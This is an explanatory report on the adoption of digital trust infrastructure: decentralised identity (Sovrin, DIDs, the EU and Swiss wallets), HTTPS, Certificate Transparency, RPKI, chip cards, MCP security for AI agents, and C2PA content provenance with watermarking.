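The hospital then asks for proof of her licence and sends a random number. If she agrees, the app returns the credential and signs the number with her private key. A thief who had copied only the credential could not sign the number.

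Finally the hospital, which is the relying party (usually called the verifier in this field), reads the board's identifier in the credential, looks it up on the ledger to find the board's public key, and checks the signature with it. The hospital also checks whether the board has revoked the licence.

In this transaction, the ledger only supplies the board's public key and, in some designs, the revocation list. A website can do the same. If the identifier is did:web:nursing.example, software fetches the key from a file on the site nursing.example. Alternatively, a health ministry could send every hospital a list of approved boards and their keys.

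A ledger has some advantages over a website. A hacker who took over the nursing board's site could replace the board's key, while changing a ledger entry would require the board's private key or the help of many of the ledger's operators. The entry could also outlast the board. But the ledger doesn't show that the identifier belongs to the real nursing board. The hospital must learn this from someone it trusts, which is the problem that certification authorities were supposed to solve.

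The nurse also gains less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests, because the board still decides whether she has a licence. A critic quoted in PortSwigger's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities* pointed out that external authorities still administer the credentials, even though people may own their identifiers.

### Sovrin from launch to archive

Sovrin went live on 31 July 2017. *Launching the Sovrin Network* (Windley, 2017) describes a ceremony with almost 50 participants around the world. The ledger's first block held the identifiers and public keys of six trustees and ten stewards, the organisations that ran its computers. Windley wrote that transactions would remain part of the ledger "for all time".

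Sovrin Foundation (2017) offered the Sovrin network as "a free public utility". At first only some organisations could write to it. It later opened to any organisation that wanted to issue credentials, and by then the government of British Columbia was already using it, according to Ledger Insights' *Sovrin ready to issue blockchain credentials*.

The foundation hoped to raise money by selling a digital token, but ran out of funds first. On 13 March 2020, its chief executive, Heather Dahl, announced a move to volunteer staff in *The Status of the Sovrin Foundation* (Dahl, 2020) and blamed the economic climate. She resigned two days later over what she called in her letter a "philosophical division" with the board and its business partners. The foundation had laid off nine full-time and six part-time employees, according to CoinDesk's *Sovrin Foundation Sheds All Paid Staff*. Registering the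 token sale with US regulators would have cost another $2 million to $4 million.

Insiders disagreed about the cause. The former chief technology officer told CoinDesk that fundraising had collapsed when the pandemic began, but an anonymous source at the foundation called the pandemic a minor factor. The source said an investor had offered $5 million in October 2019, but the board and Evernym spent four months negotiating, partly to protect Evernym's earlier investors, while the money ran out.

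Volunteers kept the network running for another four years. In October 2024 the foundation announced that it would probably shut the ledger down by 31 March 2025, as ID Tech's *‘The Community Moved On’* (2024) reported at the time. The notice on its website, which Sovrin Foundation (2025) dates 8 February 2025, gives several reasons:

- No new "transaction endorsers", the organisations with permission to write to the ledger, had joined in 2024.
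- Unclear regulation had discouraged investment.
- Problems with the test network had diverted resources from upgrading the stewards' computers.
- Stewards took little part in governance, and the trustees faced a $2 million debt from the previous board.

The state of Utah dissolved the Sovrin Foundation on 21 May 2025 at the board's request. Sovrin Foundation (2026) reported that the ledger survives as a read-only archive run by Trinsic, an identity company whose founders include a former Sovrin employee. Hospitals and others that rely on the credentials can still look up old keys there. The network was designed to avoid dependence on any single organisation, but its credentials now depend on Trinsic continuing to run the archive.

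### uPort, ION and the dispute over the standard

Other projects used general-purpose blockchains. *Deployment of a Blockchain-Based Self-Sovereign Identity* (2018) named uPort alongside Sovrin as an early initiative. The company ConsenSys built uPort on the Ethereum blockchain, and the Swiss city of Zug tested it for residents' digital IDs in 2017. In 2021 the team split uPort into two successor projects. Microsoft's ION, whose first full version came out the same year, recorded identifiers through the Bitcoin blockchain. Microsoft's credential service later dropped ION and kept did:web, which uses an ordinary website.

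All these projects needed a common format for identifiers, which W3C was developing. Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected when its working group proposed the final standard in 2021, according to *Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, session notes from the identity workshop IIW.

Google complained that the standard was useful only with "DID methods". Each method defines how to create and look up identifiers in one system, and developers had already proposed more than 100. Software that could read a Sovrin identifier might therefore not be able to read one from ION. Google and Mozilla also pointed out that the standard permitted centralised methods, as Downes noted. Downes would have liked at least one method that worked everywhere from the start.

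Supporters were angry about the timing. The three companies had rarely taken part in the working group and had not raised these objections there, according to Biometric Update's *Decentralized Identifiers 1.0 are now a W3C standard*. Sporny circulated an open letter complaining that W3C's new procedure would let the objectors help decide on their own objections. In the end, W3C's director made the decision and overruled all three, according to W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0*. W3C (2022) published the standard on 19 July.

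The objectors' predictions were largely right. A hospital cannot reasonably support 100 ways of looking up a key, and Microsoft and at least one other large adopter chose methods without a blockchain.

### Competing explanations for the failure

Allen blames the movement's compromises. In an October talk, Allen (2024) called did:web "watered-down" and argued that supporters had given up decentralisation and privacy in pursuit of adoption. He said their product had become hard to distinguish from the systems it was meant to replace, so governments and large companies were winning. Writing for the essay's tenth anniversary, Allen (2026) also criticised his own principles as loose enough for companies to exploit. His draft revision has 16 principles instead of ten.

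Trinsic came to the opposite conclusion. In *Trinsic Assumes Caretaker Role for the Sovrin Network Archive*, Cejvan argues that "uncompromising idealism" was a main cause of Sovrin's demise because Sovrin's strict requirements drove customers to alternatives. Developers used the test network eagerly, but few projects reached the main one. Trinsic has since switched to helping businesses accept existing digital IDs, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

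Sovrin's history fits Trinsic's explanation better. Sovrin kept its ledger and privacy technology to the end and still lost its users. It was also reliable, as Cejvan reports 99.9999% uptime over the last three years, or less than two minutes of downtime.

Allen's 2025 slide deck, *Sad State of Decentralized Identity and What to Do About It*, puts more weight on capture by Apple and Google. Allen argues that they captured the EU's identity system through the standard for mobile driving licences, that US states are following because it is cheap, and that federal funding for decentralised identity has collapsed. Allen also describes a choice between being "pure but irrelevant" and "adopted but compromised", which comes close to conceding Trinsic's point. Capture may explain who won, but it cannot explain Sovrin's first crisis, because Apple did not put a state driving licence in its wallet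 app until 2022, two years after Sovrin had lost its paid staff.

A lack of demand explains more of the timeline. As with email certificates, nurses had a reason to wait for hospitals, and hospitals for nurses. Riley Hughes, Trinsic's chief executive and Sovrin's second employee, wrote on LinkedIn that "the community moved on". No new software vendors added support for Sovrin in 2024, and stewards had no incentive to keep running its computers. Trinsic accounted for about half of the main network's activity at its peak, excluding revocation entries, so its change of business in 2024 probably contributed to the decline.

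There is less direct evidence about relying parties, because these accounts come mostly from people who built or sold the technology. Hospitals, banks and shops that never adopted it had no reason to explain why.

### Mobile driving licences

Digital credentials have been adopted much more widely than identity blockchains. A mobile driving licence, for example, is a credential that a licensing authority signs and the holder keeps in an app such as Apple's or Google's wallet. In the United States, the association of state licensing agencies distributes the authorities' public keys, so the signature can be checked without a blockchain.

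The design keeps one of Allen's principles, that people should reveal as little as possible. Suppose a shop needs to know only that a customer is over 21. When the state issues the customer's licence, it joins each detail (name, address, birth date, "over 21") to a different random string, hashes each result, and signs the list of hashes. The customer's phone sends the shop the signed list and just one detail, "over 21: yes", with its random string. The shop hashes the detail and string together and checks that the result is on the list.

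The random strings protect the details the customer doesn't share. Without them, the shop could hash every possible birth date, about 36,500 for a century, until one matched the list. Even with them, the signed list is the same each time, so two shops could compare records and recognise the customer. Issuers can prevent this by supplying a batch of licences with different random strings, so the phone can use a new licence each time.

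US airport security officers already accept mobile licences from many states, so these licences have reached the last stage of adoption in at least one setting. They are also shaping a standard that W3C is writing to let websites request a credential from a visitor's wallet. One member objected because the draft relies on an international standard for mobile licences that is not free to access. W3C (2026) agreed that this was a serious concern but overruled the objection, citing "deployment reality".

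### The Swiss e-ID

Switzerland's planned electronic identity (e-ID) is closer to what Allen wanted. Voters rejected a first version in 2021, with 64% against, because private companies would have run it. They approved a redesigned, state-run version on 28 September 2025, with 50.4% in favour (Loh and Aad, 2026, *Switzerland's Trek Toward a National Digital Identity System*). Allen's slides list it among the few hopeful developments because it uses decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials.

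C4DT's *The Swiss Confederation E-ID Public Sandbox Trust Infrastructure* describes an early Swiss government test system on Hyperledger Indy, the blockchain software behind Sovrin. The current design keeps the decentralised identifiers but stores them in a central registry, according to the Swiss federal government's *Roadmap for the swiyu Public Beta Trust Infrastructure*. The registry holds issuers' public keys and revocation data but no personal data from the credentials. Google and Mozilla had objected to this centralised kind of decentralised identifier.

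The project has funding and a legal basis but has not launched. The Swiss Federal Audit Office put the approved budget at about 182 million francs and the expected yearly running costs at 25 million. The government first aimed to launch in the third quarter of 2026, but moved the date to 1 December after auditors found important tasks unfinished, according to Biometric Update's *Why Switzerland postponed the rollout of its digital ID*.

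In June 2026 it postponed the e-ID again, this time without setting a new date. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the delay to advances in AI. People will apply for the e-ID online, so the office wants better deepfake detection and more protection against malware on their phones. The registry should still open in the first half of 2027 and could support other credentials, such as driving licences, before the e-ID exists. Inside IT's *Bund sucht Leitung E-ID* (2026) reports that the office still had no date in late October and that two participants in the public consultation had proposed a simpler "E-ID to Go" for age checks in the meantime.

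A Swiss university study found four in five small and medium-sized firms unprepared for the e-ID, according to a headline in ICTjournal's *L'e-ID arrivera plus tard que prévu à cause de l'IA* (2026).

### The EU wallet

The European Union has the largest plan. Its law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds credentials such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. Using it is voluntary. Organisations that rely on these credentials will find the issuers' keys through official lists, not a public blockchain.

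Most countries will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet in September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying on 2 December that practically no country would be on time. Latvia expects its wallet in the first half of 2027. The two accounts may differ because a country can release an app before it meets every EU requirement, and the European Commission is still working on the rules for certifying wallets.

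Germany's parliament passed the necessary law on 15 October 2026. Leisegang (2026), in *Schwuppdiwupp, die digitale Brieftasche kommt*, reported that the app, d-you, would launch within weeks in a reduced version, and criticised its few functions and weak data protection. *Digitaler Personalausweis*, a guide for German consumers, gives early 2027 as the launch date.

The deadline only requires governments to offer a wallet. Banks and some other businesses that must verify their customers' identities have until the end of 2027 to accept the wallets, so there is little evidence yet about how many Europeans will use them or how many decisions will depend on them.

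## Security infrastructure that did spread, and how long it took

Website certificates are the part of the 1990s certificate plan that reached almost everyone, which took about twenty years. Browsers use them for HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. A few other security systems have also spread, one of them in about five years.

### Two decades of unencrypted pages

Netscape released SSL in 1995. Internet engineers took it over, renamed it TLS (Transport Layer Security) in 1999, and published HTTPS as a standard in 2000. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that HTTPS was then largely confined to financial transactions, where the card industry required it. On most other sites, anyone who controlled part of the network could read a page or change it before it reached the reader.

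Site owners had little reason to switch to HTTPS. They had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it, and an unencrypted site worked just as well for visitors. As late as 2015, only about 30% to 45% of page loads in Google Chrome used HTTPS, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issued its first publicly trusted certificate on 14 September 2015. It issues certificates for free through a fully automated process.

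Suppose a bakery owns the site example.com. A program on its web server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string, which the program must place at an agreed address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the string there, it takes this as evidence that the program controls the site and signs a certificate linking example.com to the bakery's public key. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before the certificate expires. Automation also reduces the risk of configuration errors (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019, *Let's Encrypt*).

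The certificate shows who controls a web address, not who the baker is, so a computer can do the checking in seconds.

Browsers accept certificates only from authorities they already trust, which makes it hard for a new authority to start. IdenTrust, an established authority, signed Let's Encrypt's own certificate, so browsers that trusted IdenTrust accepted Let's Encrypt immediately. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) says the service could not have launched without this help. Hosting companies then built Let's Encrypt into their products. It first issued a million certificates in a single day in September 2018, largely because Squarespace and Shopify had integrated it.

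### What pushed HTTPS past half

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that HTTPS carried most desktop browsing in Chrome and Firefox by February 2017. Its share had risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016. Worldwide, HTTPS grew from 58% of page loads in 2017 to 81% in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Let's Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone*.

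Let's Encrypt probably does not explain most of the early rise in encrypted page loads. A few large sites account for much of what people read, and those sites could afford certificates. Many had already switched after reports of surveillance and tampering. In February 2017, half of the top sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most small sites did not support HTTPS at all. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Savage and Voelker, 2018) likewise attributed the high share of encrypted page loads to a minority of popular sites.

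Small sites followed, probably mainly because of free certificates. *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, reports that at least 88% of websites now use TLS and that over 60% of those get their certificates from Let's Encrypt.

Browser warnings came too late to explain the climb to half. Chrome and Firefox began warning people about entering passwords and card numbers on unencrypted pages only in early 2017, and Chrome first marked every unencrypted page "Not secure" in July 2018. The warnings may well have driven the later growth. The evidence that search ranking drove adoption is weaker. Google gave encrypted sites an advantage in its results that it called "a very lightweight signal". The US government required federal sites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, but this directly affected only a small part of the web.

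HTTPS use in Chrome levelled off around 2020, at 95% to 99% of page loads. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in October that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection to a public site. They explained that people overlook the "Not secure" label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data. In 2015, most pages would have triggered the new warning, which would have made it too disruptive. In a trial of the new setting, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

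Browser makers can also force changes on sites that already use HTTPS. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave just over three months' notice that Chrome would stop trusting a common type of key used by certificate authorities. The change is part of the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. From 15 March 2027, visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning.

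### Certificate Transparency

Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and obtained certificates that could be used to impersonate Gmail. Google had not asked for them and had no routine way to learn that they existed.

Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate. The browser checks for them. Google can then search the logs for certificates in its name and have any false ones revoked.

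Google engineers published the Certificate Transparency specification in 2013. Chrome required it for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule that October. Because Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted only 90 days, a large part of the web replaced its certificates within months. By the end of 2018, therefore, more than half of the certificates in use were almost certainly logged.

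Website owners had to do nothing. Certification authorities did the work because they could not sell certificates that Chrome rejected. But the browser confirms only that a certificate is in the logs, so someone still has to check them for certificates the site's owner did not request. A small business is less likely to do this than a company like Google.

### Signed route origins

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. The protocol they use, Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), has no built-in check on these announcements. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can therefore attract traffic meant for those addresses, and thieves have stolen cryptocurrency this way.

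RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets the holder of a block of internet addresses sign a record of which network may announce it. If a university signs a record naming network 64500 and network 64501 announces the university's addresses, any network that checks the record will find the announcement invalid and can drop it. Signing protects the university only if other networks make this check. If the university has signed nothing, a network that checks will find no record and will usually accept the announcement.

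Internet engineers standardised RPKI in 2012. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, Internet Measurement Conference 2025) reports that by April 2025 signed records covered 51.5% of the address space in use in IPv4, the older and still dominant type of internet address. This was 2.5 to 3 times the 2019 level, which implies that coverage was about 17% to 21% in 2019. Coverage therefore grew by less than three percentage points a year before 2019 and by more than five a year afterwards.

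The acceleration roughly coincides with large networks starting to reject invalid routes. Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for many sites, was among the first, in 2018, according to *RPKI* (2024). Rejection makes signing more valuable, so it is a plausible cause, but Gouda and colleagues did not test it. They also credit better tools from the address registries, and some cloud companies now require customers to sign. Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, describe the growth in signed routes as remarkably steady over the previous four years. If rejection were the main cause, growth should arguably have kept accelerating as more carriers began rejecting invalid routes.

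If a large carrier signs a record for a whole block before its customers have records for their parts of it, the customers' announcements become invalid and the customers may lose their internet connection. Carriers told Gouda and colleagues that coordinating with customers had slowed them down. In some networks, coverage stayed high for months or years and then fell to almost none, possibly because nobody renewed the records.

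Coverage is very uneven. In the region served by RIPE, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, it passed 50% in January 2021 and reached almost 80% by April 2025. China holds 8.9% of the IPv4 space in use but had signed records for only about 3% of its share. Ten organisations could raise global coverage by seven percentage points.

Few networks check the records themselves. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) cites a measurement that 27% enforce the check, and says the others mainly fear losing traffic because of mistaken records. However, all but one of the largest carriers were enforcing the check by May 2024, which also protects the networks behind them. The share of networks with at least partial protection rose from 44% to 81% in 2023, according to the Internet Society's *Huge growth in networks benefiting from routing security*.

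An attack in January 2024 showed how much now depends on the records. A hacker logged into the registry account of the Spanish carrier Orange España with the password "ripeadmin" and changed the carrier's records, which made many of its genuine routes invalid. Other networks dropped those routes, and the visibility of one fell below 20%.

The protection works best against accidents. A determined attacker can forge a path that appears to end at the authorised network (APNIC, 2024). A newer type of record, which lists a network's legitimate providers, could expose some forged paths, but only about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026 (APNIC, *RPKI's 2025 year in review*, 2026).

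### Chip cards in American shops

A magnetic stripe gives the shop the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip contains a secret key and computes a new code for each payment, so a stolen code won't work for the next one. Europay, Mastercard and Visa published a common chip standard in 1996. Much of Europe switched to chips in the 2000s, while American shops kept using the stripe.

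In the United States, the bank that issued a card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought a chip terminal mainly saved the bank money. On 1 October 2015 the card networks changed their rules so that the loss fell on whichever side had not upgraded. If a thief copied a chip card's stripe and used the copy at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop's side now had to pay.

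By around 2018, more than half of in-store card payments used a chip. Petrol pumps are expensive to replace, so the card networks postponed the new rule for them until April 2021, and many stations waited. The rule did not help with online fraud, because a shopper who types in a card number does not use the chip.

### DNSSEC and IPv6

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Without them, an attacker can direct a site's visitors to another computer by sending their browsers a false address. Engineers published a first version in 1997 and replaced it with the present design in 2005. Adoption is still below 10%. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to a collective action problem, since signatures are of little use until others check them. HTTPS probably weakened the case for DNSSEC too, because a browser sent to an impostor's computer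 will usually detect that the computer lacks a valid certificate for the site.

IPv6 is a newer version of the internet's addressing system, with room for far more devices than the older IPv4. Like the security technologies in this section, it needs many separate organisations to act, though it does not itself check security or enforce rules. Engineers first standardised it in 1998, and it now serves about half of internet users. A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so early adopters had to keep running both systems. Most organisations could put off the change by letting many devices share one IPv4 address.

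### Adoption times compared

The dates for Certificate Transparency and chip cards are approximate.

| Technology | First standard | Passed half | Years taken | Present level | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Early 2017, desktop page loads | 17 | 97% to over 99% of Chrome page loads on public sites | Free automated certificates, then browser warnings |
| Certificate Transparency | 2013 | About 2018, certificates in use | 5 | Nearly all publicly trusted certificates | Chrome refused certificates without it |
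| RPKI records | 2012 | May 2024, IPv4 routes | 12 | 60% of routes | Large networks began rejecting invalid routes |
| Chip cards (US) | 1996 | About 2018, in-store card payments | 22 | Large majority of in-store card payments | Liability shift in 2015 |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Not yet | 21 so far | Single digits | None |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 2026, internet users | 28 | About 50% of users | None |

The RPKI level comes from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), which put it about six percentage points higher than in February 2025.

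Each row has a different denominator, and the choice of denominator can greatly change the result. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search for cats on Google, which is encrypted, and open the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads are encrypted. The other returns to the search page between results, so 50% of his are.

Pages on private networks, such as a router's settings page, cause a similar problem because they cannot easily get certificates. Excluding them raises Chrome's HTTPS share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%. Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) reports that 7.9% of page loads in Firefox could not be upgraded to HTTPS. Local networks accounted for 5.5 percentage points of that, and only 2.4 points were truly insecure. ISRG nevertheless reports that HTTPS has stayed at around 80% of Firefox connections worldwide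 since about 2020. A forecaster could therefore choose almost any figure from 80% to 99% for the same technology.

Signed records also look like protection where nobody checks them. In May 2024, APNIC found that Saudi Arabia had signed 90% of its routes but that its networks rejected no invalid routes. Of the four stages of adoption, the RPKI row measures "used", while the Certificate Transparency row comes close to "relied on" because Chrome rejects certificates that fail the check.

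Adoption time also depends on the starting date. HTTPS took 17 years from its standard but 22 from Netscape's release of SSL. Chip cards took 22 years from their standard but only about three from the liability shift. The longer chip-card figure is the better guide for a new standard with no similar rule expected.

Leaving out unfinished cases makes adoption look faster than it is. The four technologies that clearly passed 50% adoption took 14 years on average. Adding IPv6 raises the average to almost 17 years, and DNSSEC would raise it further, since it has already taken 21 years and is still far below 50%.

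### What the internet's history suggests for AI agents

Bucknall and colleagues apply this history to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to give AI agents a standard way to use outside tools. By February 2026, one researcher had identified over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP's security will become harder to fix as more software depends on it, as happened with the web.

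They have some evidence that this has begun. A study they cite found that 96.6% of the tested servers that used authorisation had a flaw related to MCP's original sign-up procedure. A November 2025 revision introduced a replacement but kept the old procedure as a fallback so that existing software would still work. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed certain commands to the operating system without checking them. One proposed fix would have broken every existing server launched that way. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP and that application developers were responsible for the safeguards.

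One proposal for MCP takes three remedies from HTTPS: free tools that scan and certify servers, default warnings about uncertified servers, and purchasing rules from governments or large companies. The remedies are reasonable, but HTTPS is a single case in which several changes overlapped, so it cannot show which remedies would work for MCP.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown empirically that MCP has a security deficit. Their four main examples (HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI) were all adopted slowly, and IPv6 was developed mainly because addresses were running out. Certificate Transparency spread quickly because a dominant browser required it. It would have been a useful counterexample, especially since control of MCP is also concentrated. Two lead maintainers have the final say over the protocol, and eight companies dominate the foundation that hosts it. Bucknall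 and colleagues criticise this arrangement as unaccountable but concede that it might make security easier to impose.

They also advise treating the difficulty of securing the internet as a lower bound on the difficulty of securing AI agents, which goes further than their evidence. The internet protocols already worked and only needed to be adopted, whereas some weaknesses of AI agents have no reliable fix yet. That could make the problem harder, but they also note that better models might remove some of the weaknesses without any change to the protocol. Certification would have limits too, because a server can change after it is certified. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark behaved well for 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address.

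## Content provenance for AI-generated and camera-made media

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Signatures and certificates like those behind HTTPS protect the coalition's picture records, which it calls Content Credentials. As AI-generated pictures improved, the C2PA standard became a large part of the technology industry's response to deepfakes. Google, OpenAI and other AI companies committed during the Biden administration to develop systems that would "ensure that users know when content is AI generated", according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

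Keeping that promise depends on several companies. The generator has to mark the picture, other companies' software has to preserve the mark, and the app that displays the picture has to show viewers that it is marked.

### A signed record and a hidden mark

Content Credentials are usually stored inside the file, in one or more manifests. C2PA defines a manifest as containing assertions, or statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture. A claim ties the assertions to the picture's content, normally with a hash, and the camera or program signs the claim. A video from OpenAI's app Sora, for example, had a record that included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". If someone edits a signed picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, creating a history like those in W3C's PROV format.

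The signature reveals changes to the record but not its removal. A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file without a record, and it looks the same as the billions of pictures that never had one.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. The best known is Google's SynthID, which uses neural networks, but a much simpler watermark shows the principle. Suppose a generator randomly assigns a secret +1 or −1 to each of a picture's million pixels and adds that number to the pixel's brightness, which is measured from 0 to 255. The change is too small for anyone to notice. To look for the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pixel's secret number, and averages the million results.

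The average is close to 0 in an unmarked picture, because the positive and negative results nearly cancel, and close to 1 in a marked one. If pixels typically differ from the average brightness by about 50, chance moves the result by only about 0.05 (50 divided by the square root of a million). Even if compression removed three quarters of the pattern's strength, the remaining 0.25 would still stand out.

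A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, and only someone with the right detector can read it. OpenAI therefore uses both methods for the images its products generate. The manifest gives the details, and the SynthID watermark may still reveal the image's origin if the manifest is lost. C2PA also allows manifests to be stored in an outside repository, so a watermark containing a reference number could help a viewer find a manifest that the file has lost. For this to work, someone has to maintain the repository, and the viewer's software has to check it.

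Google first offered SynthID to a limited group of cloud customers in August 2023. According to PPC Land, it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and people had used Google's Gemini app to check for the mark 50 million times. The app had therefore run at most one check for every 2,000 marked items. People can also check in other ways, and some of the app's checks may have been on unmarked pictures, but marking has clearly grown far faster than checking.

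Checking has since become easier. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces that anyone can now use its detector, which also recognises content from partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. But the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warns that internet users have built tools that supposedly remove SynthID marks.

### How a picture loses its record

A picture editor may crop, brighten and caption a press photograph that the camera has signed. Starling Lab calls such changes routine and ethical, but they alter the file's hash, so the editor needs a program that can write a new manifest. The Japanese technology writer 小寺 (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* that, for video, Adobe Premiere can do this but the specialised programs that newsrooms use cannot.

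Next, the editor uploads the picture to the newspaper's publishing system, which may discard the manifest. The company that delivers the newspaper's pages to readers often recompresses the picture into smaller copies for phones. If it copies the old manifest into the new file, the signature no longer matches the picture. Finally, the website or app has to show the reader that a record exists.

The camera, the editing program, the upload, the recompression and the display make five steps. If each preserves the record 90% of the time, the share of pictures that reach readers with a usable record is

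0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. For 90% of pictures to arrive intact, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that losses at each step are independent. In practice, a program usually keeps all credentials or drops them all, so one newspaper might preserve nearly all its credentials while another loses every one because of a single program in its workflow.

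In October 2025, *The Washington Post* posted a Sora video to eight large social media platforms, and all eight removed its Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a video description that viewers had to click to see. A platform can read the credential, add a label and then delete the credential, as YouTube may have done. Viewers then have to trust the platform's label because they can no longer check the credential's signature themselves.

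### What ships and what people use

The standard is well developed. In February, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3, which added live video and plain text. The coalition has also run a programme since late 2025 to test whether products follow the standard.

Many products support Content Credentials. Cult of Mac lists Leica, Sony and Nikon among the camera makers that use them, and Canon does too. Google's Pixel 10 phones have supported them since launching in 2025, and in May 2026 Google said that Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones would soon sign video as well, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026). Samsung's recent Galaxy phones attach them to pictures edited with AI, and OpenAI and Google add them to images their AI models generate.

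Even companies that support the standard do not always apply it to their generators' output. In *The Washington Post*'s test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

Few images on news sites carry signed provenance credentials. The standards body IPTC checks for them with a crawler called Metawatch. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that on 1 July 2026 the crawler found credentials in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. News organisations have been among the C2PA standard's main supporters, but the AI company OpenAI had signed the most images, with six. IPTC had signed four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any.

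Two of the 15 failed the check. One had an expired certificate, and the other had been changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network recompresses an image.

Metawatch cannot show whether credentials are missing because photographers leave signing off or because websites delete them. If 59% of credentials survived, only about 0.37% of the images would have started with one. Either very few images start with a credential, or far more than 41% of credentials are lost. The measured share of images with credentials had risen from 0.09% in May, but so few images are signed that a handful of new ones can double it.

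Broadcasters may be using credentials internally more than is publicly visible. 小寺 writes that more of the photographs broadcasters receive now have credentials and that the system is starting to work in practice. An editor could rely on a credential when choosing a picture even if the newspaper's website later deletes the credential, and Metawatch would not detect that use.

### Labels on social media

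The publication Indicator, which investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI content as promised. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool.

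Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

IPTC (2026) explains many of the failures. OpenAI and Google both used Content Credentials but followed different versions of the standard. Meta instead used an older, unsigned kind of metadata that IPTC had designed. Each platform could read only some of these signals.

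| Platform | Labelled OpenAI's content | Labelled Google's content | Labelled Meta's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three companies. If the companies' tools supplied similar numbers of posts, that would explain why both platforms scored two thirds. The failures therefore had little to do with chance. Pinterest could raise its score sharply by reading Google's version of the standard. IPTC recommends that all generators use both kinds of metadata. Google announced in May that Instagram would soon support C2PA labels.

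The improvement between Indicator's two audits helps the coalition's argument that the remaining problems are fixable. When the first audit was published, Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, admitted that platforms displayed credentials inconsistently and said that many read them only for internal purposes. He expected more platforms to show labels in the coming months, and four of the five did improve. But the two audits used different samples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

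The coalition also reports that TikTok, which joined its steering committee in July 2026, has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated (C2PA, 2026). That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own labels, so it does not show how much the credentials contributed. It also leaves out the AI-generated items that TikTok missed. If TikTok labelled only a third of all AI content, as in the March audit, it would have missed about 6 billion items. The true rate could be higher, since the audit did not include videos from TikTok's own tool.

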